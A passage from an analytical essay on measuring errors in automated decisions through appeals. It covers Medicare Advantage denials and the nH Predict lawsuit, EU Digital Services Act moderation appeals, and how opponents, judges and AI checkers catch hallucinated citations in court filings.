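People with good grounds also seem to have appealed more often than others, as Shavell's argument requires. They appealed 7 of the 30 wrong denials (23%), compared with 7.5% of denials overall. But most of the errors still went uncorrected.

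Nobody had won back any of the equipment (a walker, a wheelchair, a hospital bed and a hydraulic lift). The patients included a 93-year-old with Alzheimer's disease and an 83-year-old whose mind and ability to walk were failing. With only four cases this may be chance, but it would not be surprising if the people who most need a lift were among the least able to appeal a denial.

The investigators also sampled refusals to pay doctors and hospitals for care already given, and estimated that 18.1% were wrong. Insurers had reversed 35% of those within three months, often after the provider sent a screenshot of an earlier approval. That is more than the 21% for patients, but the samples are too small to be sure the difference is real.

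In one of the payment cases, an insurer's software had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and refused a $108 bill. The insurer found the error only when the inspector general asked for the file, and then reported that the same error might have affected 163 other claims.

### Nursing care and the nH Predict lawsuit

The most contested denials concern care after a hospital stay. Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, so both sides have a lot of money at stake. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published by the HHS Office of Inspector General in June 2026, examined requests from June 2024. The 19 insurers it covered refused 12% of requests for admission to these facilities.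 Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers overturned 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. naviHealth refused 14%, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves, and 97% of its refusals were overturned on appeal.

naviHealth is also at the centre of a lawsuit over a program called nH Predict. Families of UnitedHealth patients sued in November 2023, and their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) accuses the company of using AI in place of doctors to cut off care. They say nH Predict compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care the patient will need, and that staff had to follow the estimate or risk being fired.

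| What the families allege | What UnitedHealth replies | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| The program decided coverage in place of doctors | Physicians decide; the program helps to plan care | No court has ruled on this |
| The company knew the program had a "90% error rate", because over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal | Denied | Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed nursing refusals in June 2024, but that is a reversal rate |
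| After a patient wins, the company quickly issues another denial | Denied | The court assumed this was true only to decide whether the case could go on |

A company spokesperson, quoted in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, described nH Predict as a planning tool. UnitedHealth Group denied nearly all of the families' account in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

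The inspector general's figures give the families some support, but less than they might seem to. Insurers overturned 95% of appealed nursing refusals overall, so naviHealth's 97% does little to distinguish it from reviewers who may not have used the program. Reversal rates also vary with the service and the insurer. The American Hospital Association, summarising a companion report, gives 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, with insurers ranging from 14% to 86%. Patients and doctors are unlikely to choose their appeals that much better with one insurer than with another, so some of the range must come from how insurers handle appeals.

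The families' claim about how few people appeal looks weak. The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) claimed that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but federal figures show that 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and 18% of nursing refusals are appealed.

The allegation about repeated denials would matter most to anyone using appeal records. If a patient wins an appeal on Monday and is refused again on Thursday, the records show a successful appeal even though the patient still loses the care. The families also say that the company approves the few appeals that reach the late stages, so that none reaches a judge. The Australian department similarly kept its use of averaging out of the courts by dropping each debt that the tribunal rejected.

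The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) assumed these two allegations were true, as courts must at that stage. Patients normally have to complete a four-level appeal process before suing, and none of these patients had. The judge let them sue anyway because they alleged that finishing the process was virtually impossible. He dismissed five of their seven claims, ruling that federal Medicare law overrides them, and kept two based on the insurance contract. One document promised that the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions.

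On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to give the families a wide range of internal documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Becker's reports that the documents go back to January 2017. Losing parties rarely get such access, and the documents may settle what nH Predict did, which the appeal figures cannot. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients and required the case to be ready for trial by 6 December 2027. In September Elkins (2026) moved a related deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates, so the trial may come later.

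### AI review in ordinary Medicare

Ordinary Medicare, in which the government pays for each service directly, has rarely required approval in advance. On 1 January 2026 the government began a pilot in six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which uses technologies such as AI to review requests for selected services that the government considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse. These include skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some treatments for joint and back pain.

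Ordinary Medicare's earlier approval schemes give a baseline for judging the pilot's appeals. According to KFF, reviewers refused 72,029 requests in fiscal year 2022. Patients and providers appealed 6.4% of the refusals and won 28.7% of the appeals. Appeals therefore overturned 1.8% of all refusals, a fifth of the share overturned in Medicare Advantage in 2024. That could mean that the government's reviewers made fewer mistakes, or only that they were less willing to change their minds. The success rate ranged from 22% for certain hospital outpatient procedures to 64% for medical equipment. If more than 28.7% of the pilot's appeals succeed, the mix of services could explain it as easily as the AI. A random sample like the inspector general's would distinguish the two explanations.

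### If software makes appeals cheap

An AI system can draft an appeal letter in minutes from a refusal notice and a patient's records. This lowers $c$, the cost of challenging in Shavell's model, for the people who have left most wrong denials unchallenged.

The inspector general's cases suggest that automated checking could help a good deal. In most of them, the evidence the patient needed was already in the file. One insurer refused spinal injections based on a per-session limit that is not in the Medicare rule it cited. Nobody got that refusal reversed. A program that looked up the rule and compared it with the refusal letter could have found the mistake without medical judgement.

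The federal counts also offer an indirect test of how success rates change as appeals become more common. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that patients appealed rose by about half, from 7.5% to 11.5%, and insurers still overturned more than eight in ten of the appealed denials every year. If the additional appeals had been much weaker than the rest, the success rate should have dropped. But KFF does not say why appeals rose, and the counts don't show which ones software helped to write. The rise is also small compared with what might happen if appealing took almost no effort.

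A larger rise in appeals would put pressure on the independent reviewer first. In 2024 insurers upheld about 91,000 denials on appeal, and each of those should have gone on to the independent reviewer. If appeals tripled and the success rate fell to 60% because people contested weaker cases, insurers would uphold about 566,000 denials, and the reviewer would have six times as many cases. It could hire more staff, spend less time on each case or turn to software as well. Insurers might instead concede more appeals without reading them closely, which would help individual patients but make a reversal even weaker evidence of an error.

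A fee would reduce the number of appeals but, as in the British employment tribunals, it would discourage small claims most. A $50 fee could deter someone who has been refused a $112 walker from appealing, even if they have a good case.

Errors would be easier to count if software appealed every denial automatically. The appealed cases would no longer be a selected group, so the reversal rate would equal the share of all denials that the reviewers thought wrong. Based on the inspector general's 2019 estimate, the rate would fall from about 80% to about 13%, if the reviewers had time to read every file as carefully as the investigators did and no new evidence came in.

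## Automated removal of online posts and appeals in the European Union

In the European Union, users can already complain about an automated decision almost for free. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons. The user then has six months to complain to the platform, which may not let software alone decide the complaint, as a question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) points out. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too.

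A user can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent. Users pay nothing, or in Hungary a nominal fee, and the platform covers the cost. The platform must deal with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its rulings.

The largest platforms must report on all this twice a year. Since the second half of 2025 they have had to use a common format, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). They must give the precision of their automated removals (the share that were right) and their recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught). They also file a record of each decision in a public database.

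### How much the software removes

Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by software without human review. No comparable figure exists for the whole EU. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million database records that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, although it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers call implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labelled none of their database records as fully automated.

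Nearly all these decisions enforce platforms' own rules, so an error usually means that a platform misapplied its rules. In the first half of 2025, only about 1% of the decisions concerned content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

### How many users complain

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA), users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a compilation of the platforms' reports, shows that in the second half of 2025 platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. This average includes shops as well as social networks, and the online retailer SHEIN reversed its decisions in 93.5% of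 cases.

Dividing these complaints by the number of decisions that Trujillo and colleagues took from the platforms' reports gives a rough challenge rate.

| Second half of 2025 | Decisions under the platform's own rules | Complaints per 100 decisions | Complaints that succeeded | Reversals per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 6.0 | 46% | 2.8 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 million | 6.7 | 36% | 2.4 |
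| YouTube, with advertisements | 78.2 million | 9.0 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 | 12% | 0.1 |

The rates are rough because some complaints concern earlier decisions or posts that the platform left up. Even so, more than nine in ten decisions go unchallenged on every platform in the table. Medicare Advantage patients appeal a larger share of denials, even though appealing takes them more work. In Shavell's terms, a complaint takes very little effort here, but the gain is often tiny too. Few people would spend five minutes trying to restore a comment on a football video, and many presumably know they broke the rules.

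The DSA also lets platforms discourage weak complaints by suspending people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded ones. Platforms did so 1.65 million times in that half-year, and YouTube made 1.52 million of those suspensions. Unlike Shavell's fee, a suspension doesn't deter a first complaint. The platform also decides which complaints are unfounded, so if its reviewers misread a rule, it may suspend people who were right. YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that many complaints are bad or that its reviewers rarely change their minds.

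A rise in successful appeals can reveal a problem even when the total number of appeals does not rise. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta roughly doubled its actions against nudity and sexual content, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so Meta was probably removing more posts that broke no rules. Davy warns against using these figures to calculate Meta's precision, the share of its actions that were correct, because appealed posts are not a representative sample.

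### Outside rulings, with and without the evidence

Very few users take a dispute to an outside body. The largest platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints they decided themselves. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. That figure includes cases in which nobody reviewed the post, so it cannot be read as the platforms' error rate.

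Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body, asks the platform for the disputed post. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user by default. According to the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), 7,378 of the 10,285 decisions it made from April 2025 to March 2026 were default decisions.

| What the user disputed | Decided on the merits | Platform found wrong on the merits | Decided by default |
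|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | The vast majority |
| A removed post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About two-thirds |
| A post left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About a third |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 72% |

Counting the default decisions as errors would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has a similar gap. It found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified overall, but 72.1% of those it reviewed on substance, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software.

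Default decisions also make the merits figures harder to interpret. In most of the other systems described so far, losers influenced which decisions were reviewed by choosing which to challenge. Here the platform, which won the first round, also influences this because it can fail to provide the post. It might not provide the post because it expects to lose, or because it can't find it, as platforms often tell the Centre. For removed posts, the Centre made nearly 1,800 decisions and found about 310 errors in the 600 cases it could review. The share of those removals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if the platform was right in every default case, to 84%, if it was wrong in every one.

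Winning a case may not change what the platform does either. Eder and colleagues report that posts ended up as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but about 13% at Meta. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and in under 7% at Meta. This could be one reason so few people use the outside bodies. Appeals Centre Europe also complains that platforms hardly tell users about them.

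People usually notice when their own posts are removed, but those harmed by abuse that stays online may never report it. Civil society groups search for such abuse and use the outside bodies to challenge platforms' decisions in bulk. Three groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 disputes that the Centre could review, and it ruled against the platform in 68% of them. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed disputes, mostly over hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. The groups choose which disputes to send, so these percentages are not the platforms' error rates. But the results show that people with a stake in finding errors can expose weaknesses, such as poor moderation in a small language. However, the Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform carried out its rulings for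 these groups.

### Testing a platform against its own target

A few thousand outside rulings can't show how accurately a platform handles hundreds of millions of posts. Its own reversals can do so in one direction, because they set a floor on the number of wrong removals. Agarwal and colleagues use that floor to test a promise. Before a batch of decisions begins, the platform declares an error budget $b$, the share of removals it will allow to be wrong. Let $D$ be the number of removals in the batch. If the platform later reverses $R$ of them, and a share $\varepsilon$ of those reversals were undeserved, it has missed its target if

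$$\frac{(1 - \varepsilon)R}{D} > b.$$

In the paper's illustration, a platform removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of them, against a budget of 3%. The budget allows 30,000 wrong removals, and the platform has conceded 47,000, or 4.7%. It could reply that some reversals were mistakes or goodwill gestures. But to get back under 30,000, it would have to show that more than 17,000 of the 47,000 were not real errors:

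$$1 - \frac{bD}{R} = 1 - \frac{30{,}000}{47{,}000} = 36.2\%.$$

Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value with every finding, so that readers can judge whether a platform could have been wrong about more than a third of the complaints it granted. The value falls quickly as the number of reversals approaches the budget. With 32,000 reversals, the finding would fail if just over 6% of them were undeserved.

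The lower bound holds regardless of who complains or how early the reversals are counted, so there is no need to wait for the last complaint. The platform in the example passes 30,000 reversals when 64% of its eventual total have arrived, and a platform that will eventually have 150,000 would pass 30,000 at 20%.

The paper applies the same idea to posts left up. Suppose the platform removed one million posts itself and another 140,000 only after users reported them. Even if every removal was right, its recall was at most 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%, so it missed a 95% target. This calculation works only if the million includes every route by which the platform removes such posts.

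### Why nobody can run the test yet

The DSA requires platforms to report their accuracy but not to declare a target beforehand, so reversals cannot be compared with one. It also leaves open how platforms calculate accuracy. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) gives an error rate of about 6%, based on the videos and ads that the company reinstated after an appeal. Because this rate is calculated from reversals, reversals cannot show that it is wrong, and a platform could lower such a rate by granting fewer appeals.

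TikTok's newer figures look easier to test, but they don't clearly contradict each other. For the second half of 2025, it reported a precision of 97.6%, which implies that 2.4% of its automated removals were wrong. Its reversals came to 2.8% of its decisions, more than the implied errors. The difference would disappear if about 13% of the reversals did not belong in the comparison, and some surely don't, because some complaints concern human decisions, posts that TikTok left up, or decisions from before July. Because the 97.6% is a measurement rather than a target, a real contradiction would show only that the figures are inconsistent.

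A platform could try to do without a target by setting the limit at the highest error count consistent with a random audit. Agarwal and colleagues show that this tests the audit rather than the moderation. If wrong removals rose from 20,000 to 60,000, a sound audit would give an estimate of about 60,000, and the limit would rise too. Reversals cover only some of the wrong removals, so they would almost always stay below the limit. The alarm would go off only if the audit or the record-keeping was faulty.

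### What a quiet result leaves open

Even with a declared target, a platform that reversed 20,000 of its million removals would be within the 3% budget whether 20,000 or 200,000 of the removals were wrong. If users could appeal only 2% of removals, the check could never find a breach, however bad the moderation was, because reversals could not exceed 2%. The proposal is that platforms report such cases as uninformative, not clean.

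Reversals also don't reveal errors that a platform's reviewers share with its software. In December 2025 a Czech photographer took a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe after Facebook removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre ruled for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. An outside body can catch these shared errors, but only in the few cases that reach it with the post attached.

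The paper reports no data, although Meta, which employs the authors, holds the records needed to try the check on Facebook and Instagram. They say a single past batch would be enough. Meta has an interest in a method that relies on a platform's own reversals and doesn't need outsiders to reread its posts. But the paper openly describes how a platform could defeat the check, for example by setting a lax target, and proposes that outsiders fix the terms in advance. Readers can check the arithmetic without trusting Meta. It is less certain whether platforms can match each reversal to the right batch of removals. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported about 30 million decisions on users' content that it had made on its own initiative under its own rules, while Trujillo and colleagues found only about 170,000 in the public database.

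## Invented citations in court filings: who catches them

It is easier to settle whether a cited court decision exists than whether a photograph broke Meta's rules, which Meta and a user can dispute for months. Since 2023 many lawyers, and even more people without lawyers, have filed documents containing hallucinated citations. The opposing party is checking the other side's argument rather than a decision it has lost, but few checkers are better placed. It receives the document, has to answer it, and can look up a case in minutes. It gains by showing that a case is invented, and no competent judge will disagree. If opponents miss these errors, it can't be because the errors are hard to judge.

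### What the main database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected rulings on hallucinated material since April 2025. His list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, downloaded the list in October, when it held 2,184 cases, and counted 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves had filed the material in 885 of those, and lawyers in 587. People without lawyers account for a similar share, 64%, of a separate British list of 100 confirmed and suspected incidents (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

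The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes this mainly to better AI models, but cases added later will probably make the decline smaller. The list held about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It now holds about 944 from before 2026, so roughly a quarter of those older cases were added later.

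The evidence that models have improved is also mixed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations. The hallucination rate fell from about 25% in the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in the best version from 2024, but rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

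Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. That depends on how many fakes nobody noticed, and his list can't show this. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers rulings in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated content, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out:

- fakes that neither the opponent nor the judge noticed
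- fakes that an opponent pointed out but the judge did not discuss
- fakes that the filer withdrew before any judge wrote about them

The list therefore gives only a minimum count, as does the number of reversals on a platform. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) argues that the true number is probably much higher, since nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers say they use AI for legal research.

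### Opponents and judges as finders

The list doesn't record who found each fake, and other published counts don't show this either. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases involving lawyers but counts discoveries by opponents and by courts together. Thomson Reuters did the same with the 22 cases it found in about a month of 2025. Bloomberg Government reports only that opponents often point out fakes and that judges sometimes discover them.

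A hand count gives a rough idea of who catches invented citations. It covers 18 American cases that articles by lawyers, law librarians and journalists describe in enough detail to show who first raised the problem.

| Who first raised the fakes | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Another party | *Mata*, *Williams*, *Montes*, *Support Community*, *Flycatcher*, *Prince Global*, *Jimenez-Fogarty*, *LeTennier*, and a case in Illinois | 9 |
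| The judge | *Noland*, *Nuvola*, *Dec*, *Perez-Castillo*, *Landberg*, *Elizondo*, *Billups*, *Withers* | 8 |
| Nobody until the appeal | The California pet-custody case | 1 |

The even split doesn't show how often opponents succeed, because these cases are not a random sample. Writers chose many of them because an opponent had missed the fakes or had won money for finding them. Opponents may also do better than rulings suggest, because an opponent who finds a fake can phone the other lawyer and have it withdrawn, while a judge who finds one is likely to write about it. But none of these cases includes a fake that nobody ever caught.

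Auditing citations would be unusually easy. An auditor could pick filed briefs at random, look up every citation, and check whether the opponent had raised each fake one. This would measure the share of fake citations that opponents catch.

### How opponents missed them

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an employee appealed after losing in the trial court, and the employee's lawyer used ChatGPT to improve the opening brief. Of the brief's 23 quotations from cases, 21 were fabricated, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). The California Court of Appeal found the fabrications itself and fined the lawyer $10,000, payable to the court. It agreed with the opponents that the appeal was frivolous but denied their request for legal fees because they "did not alert the court to the fabricated citations", as quoted in LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

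The opponents may also have missed a quicker victory. The judges said that so many invented authorities would have justified striking out the brief or dismissing the appeal. But the opponents had answered its arguments as if they were genuine, so the court did the same.

In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a Minnesota judge looked up the key cases after a hearing and found that some did not exist. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases in the brief he was answering. The judge called this troubling and wrote that courts should not be "the last line of defense against citations to fictional cases", but did not punish the lawyer, who had cited no fake cases himself. *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the order at length.

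In *Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), neither of the two opposing lawyers pointed out the errors in an appeal brief filed for a woman who had tripped on a loose brick. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that the brief cited at least three cases that seem to be fictitious and misrepresented ten others. The landowner's lawyer told the judges that he hadn't noticed, and the city's lawyer said that she had concentrated on the issue that concerned the city.

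In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), an appeal about a visa waiver, the US government also missed two non-existent cases and a false quotation in the applicant's brief. All three were in the section on the standard of review, which nobody disputed. The federal appeals court in Chicago decided not to fine the applicant's lawyer, partly for that reason, according to the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). The court added that the government's failure to notice "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

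Opponents have a fair excuse for not checking citations when the point of law is undisputed, but that can't explain why the government missed the errors in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, which the same court decided two months later. Roughly half of the cases cited in the brief either didn't exist or were mislabeled, and the judges had to find this out themselves. They fined the lawyer $5,000 and told the government it could have been more diligent.

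In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed hallucinated citations, so neither was in a position to correct the other, and the judge removed every lawyer in the case. This account comes from *AI Hallucinations in Court*, an article by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms.

### The pet-custody appeal

Opposing counsel can miss invented citations and even repeat them. A man in California wanted shared custody of a dog that he and his former partner had kept, and her lawyer refused in a letter citing two cases that did not exist. The man's lawyer replied without noticing, and later cited both cases as real in a proposed order for the judge to sign, which lawyers often draft. The judge adopted it. As the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* recounts, the man then appealed, arguing that the court had relied on invented law.

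The appeal judges agreed that the trial court had erred, but in March 2026 they upheld the order. The man had forfeited his complaint because his own lawyer had written the order and had never objected to the cases. The record he supplied was also too thin for the judges to consider his argument about the right test for pet custody.

This opponent found the error, and the reviewers confirmed it, but he found it too late. When he asked the appeal court to act on the fake citations, the woman's lawyer accused his side of incompetence for being unable to locate the case, according to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*. The court sanctioned the lawyer for citing the same fictitious authorities on appeal.

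The prisoners Garrett studied lost appeals because judges thought a proven mistake made no difference to the verdict. In the California case, nobody had to decide whether the mistake mattered, because the losing party's lawyer had helped make it.

### What finders have won

Opponents have caught invented citations since the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A passenger's lawyers relied on at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the passenger's lawyers filed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

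Courts have since begun to pay the finders. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, describes several rulings.

| Case | What the other side did | What it won |
|---|---|---|
| *Williams v. Honl* | Listed the errors in an opening brief | Just over $8,000 in fees |
| *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners* | Identified fabricated citations in several filings, then asked for sanctions | Fees for finding the fakes and for seeking sanctions |
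| *Support Community v. MPH International* | Told the filing lawyer, then opposed an attempt to withdraw the motion | Fees; the filer could not replace the fakes with new authorities |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | A co-defendant told the filing lawyer, then the judge | Permission to seek fees |

In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer kept filing AI-generated material, and the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government.

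A party has to raise the problem early to benefit. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (2026), two defendants filed a joint brief pointing out citations to non-existent cases. A third defendant then asked for fees, but its own brief hadn't mentioned the fake cases, and the judge refused.

Large firms can make these mistakes too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent American firm, learned from another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, that an emergency bankruptcy motion it had filed contained errors. Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed its filings, found more errors in earlier ones, and reported them to the court.

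### Why an opponent may not look

Checking costs the client money. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the blog post, points out that even with software, a lawyer has to examine each suspected error, rule out a typing mistake and write up the result. Many citations also support points that nobody contests. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that before AI, lawyers often checked an opponent's citations only if something looked wrong.

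In Shavell's terms, checking costs money on every brief but brings a gain only on the few that contain fakes. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, each takes five minutes to check, and the lawyer charges $400 an hour. Checking them all costs $1,000. If one brief in 50 contains a fake, and exposing it is worth $8,000 to the client in fees and a weaker opponent, the average gain is $160 per brief. A lawyer who checks every brief for this reason alone loses money. If software cuts the work to a quarter of an hour, the cost falls to $100, which is less than the average gain.

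A fee award does less to make checking worthwhile than it appears to, because it covers work on the brief with the fake citations but not on the 49 sound ones. Large awards are also rare. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the figures include fines that go to the court.

A party that expects to win anyway gains even less from checking citations. In *Noland*, *Dec* and *Landberg*, the side that missed the fakes had already won once and won again on appeal. Its lawyers may have judged, correctly, that the other side's argument would fail whatever it cited. Weak arguments may also contain more fake citations, because fewer real cases support them, but nobody has measured this.

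Some opponents can't check citations properly. American court rulings are public, but no free service holds them all. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener, the main free collection, for 27,949 citations from briefs filed before 2022 and couldn't find 2,854 of them (10%). Commercial services can charge up to $100 for a single search. Someone without a lawyer who can't find a case their opponent cited therefore has no easy way to tell whether it is invented or just missing from the free collection.

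### Is there a duty to check?

Several judges now expect parties to check each other's citations. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), a federal judge in Texas sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the city had supplied. The judge wrote that the city should have flagged the invented cases, because such errors might otherwise go undetected and lead to an outcome the law doesn't support. A judge in Mississippi repeated the warning in *Billups*.

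April Dawson, a law school dean who follows these rulings, argues that reading the other side's cases is part of representing a client properly. A lawyer who does so will notice when a case doesn't exist. Barago points to the professional rule requiring diligence. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* goes further and treats active detection as mandatory.

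Wilkinson calls it a slippery slope to punish lawyers whose own filings are accurate for missing an opponent's fake citations. The federal rule against unsupported filings applies to whoever signs them, and the rule on honesty towards the court covers a lawyer's own statements. The UIC Law Library notes that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about, but have no duty to investigate every document an opponent files. Volokh also thought at first that lawyers had no obligation to check. He still doubts that a court would sanction anyone for missing an opponent's fakes, but now advises lawyers with the right software to run it, because judges get annoyed when fakes are missed.

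So far the courts have mostly stopped short of imposing a formal duty to check an opponent's citations. They criticized the opponents in *Nuvola*, *Elizondo* and *Dec* but did not penalize them, and they denied fees to those in *Noland*. The man in the pet-custody case lost an argument that was right.

The disagreement matters most for routine citations. Both sides would expect a lawyer to read the cases on which an opponent's argument depends, and that would have been enough in *Nuvola*, where the judge found the fakes that way. A duty to check everything would also cover invented citations like those in *Dec*, which supported correct statements of law. But it would make clients pay for their lawyers to check honest opposing briefs, when the lawyer who chose the cases could check them more cheaply. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes proposals in California and Texas that put the burden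 on that lawyer instead, though such rules rely on the same people who failed to check.

### Software as the checker

The lawyer in *Noland* tried to check his ChatGPT draft by running it through three other AI systems (Claude, Gemini and Grok), but the fabrications still reached the court, according to *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* by Mixon, the managing attorney of the court that fined the lawyer.

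Liu and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested more systematically which errors AI models can catch. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They added 300 AI-written summaries of what a case had decided, which they checked by hand. The resulting 1,300 entries contained 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 had an error. They tested the models on 390 of the entries.

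GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had the highest recall, the share of errors found. It found 84.4% of the errors when working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps, and 58.2% without the search tools.

| Seeded error | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The reference belongs to a different case | 97.1% |
| The quotation has altered words | 95.2% |
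| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% |

The first two figures come from Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post that gives a slightly lower overall recall of 82.8%. The perfect score for non-existent cases is probably generous, because the researchers made up these citations with random numbers and series of law reports that don't exist, whereas a chatbot usually invents a case that looks real. But the altered quotations were harder to catch than many fakes in real filings, since only a word or two had changed. Page numbers did worst partly because they often appear only in paid databases.

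The error most likely to mislead a judge is citing a real case for a claim it doesn't support, and looking up the case name won't reveal it. An opponent who knows the law can help most with this kind of error, although the defendants in *Landberg* missed ten such claims.

### The price of a false alarm

GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Its precision was 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were wrong. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number that is low if either is low:

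$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.408 \times 0.844}{0.408 + 0.844} = 55.0\%.$$

Some false alarms came from gaps in the free collection. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener didn't have. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two-thirds.

A newer model did better on this measure and worse on recall. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, reached 76.1% precision, 62.8% recall and an F1 of 68.8%. Claude Code used its own search procedure, so the model may not explain the whole difference. The latest models would probably score higher still.

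False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in practice, because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations were wrong, far more than in an ordinary brief. Suppose 10 citations in 1,000 are wrong, each flag concerns one citation, and each system flags sound citations as often as in the test.

| Of 1,000 citations, 10 of them wrong | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations flagged | 8 | 6 |
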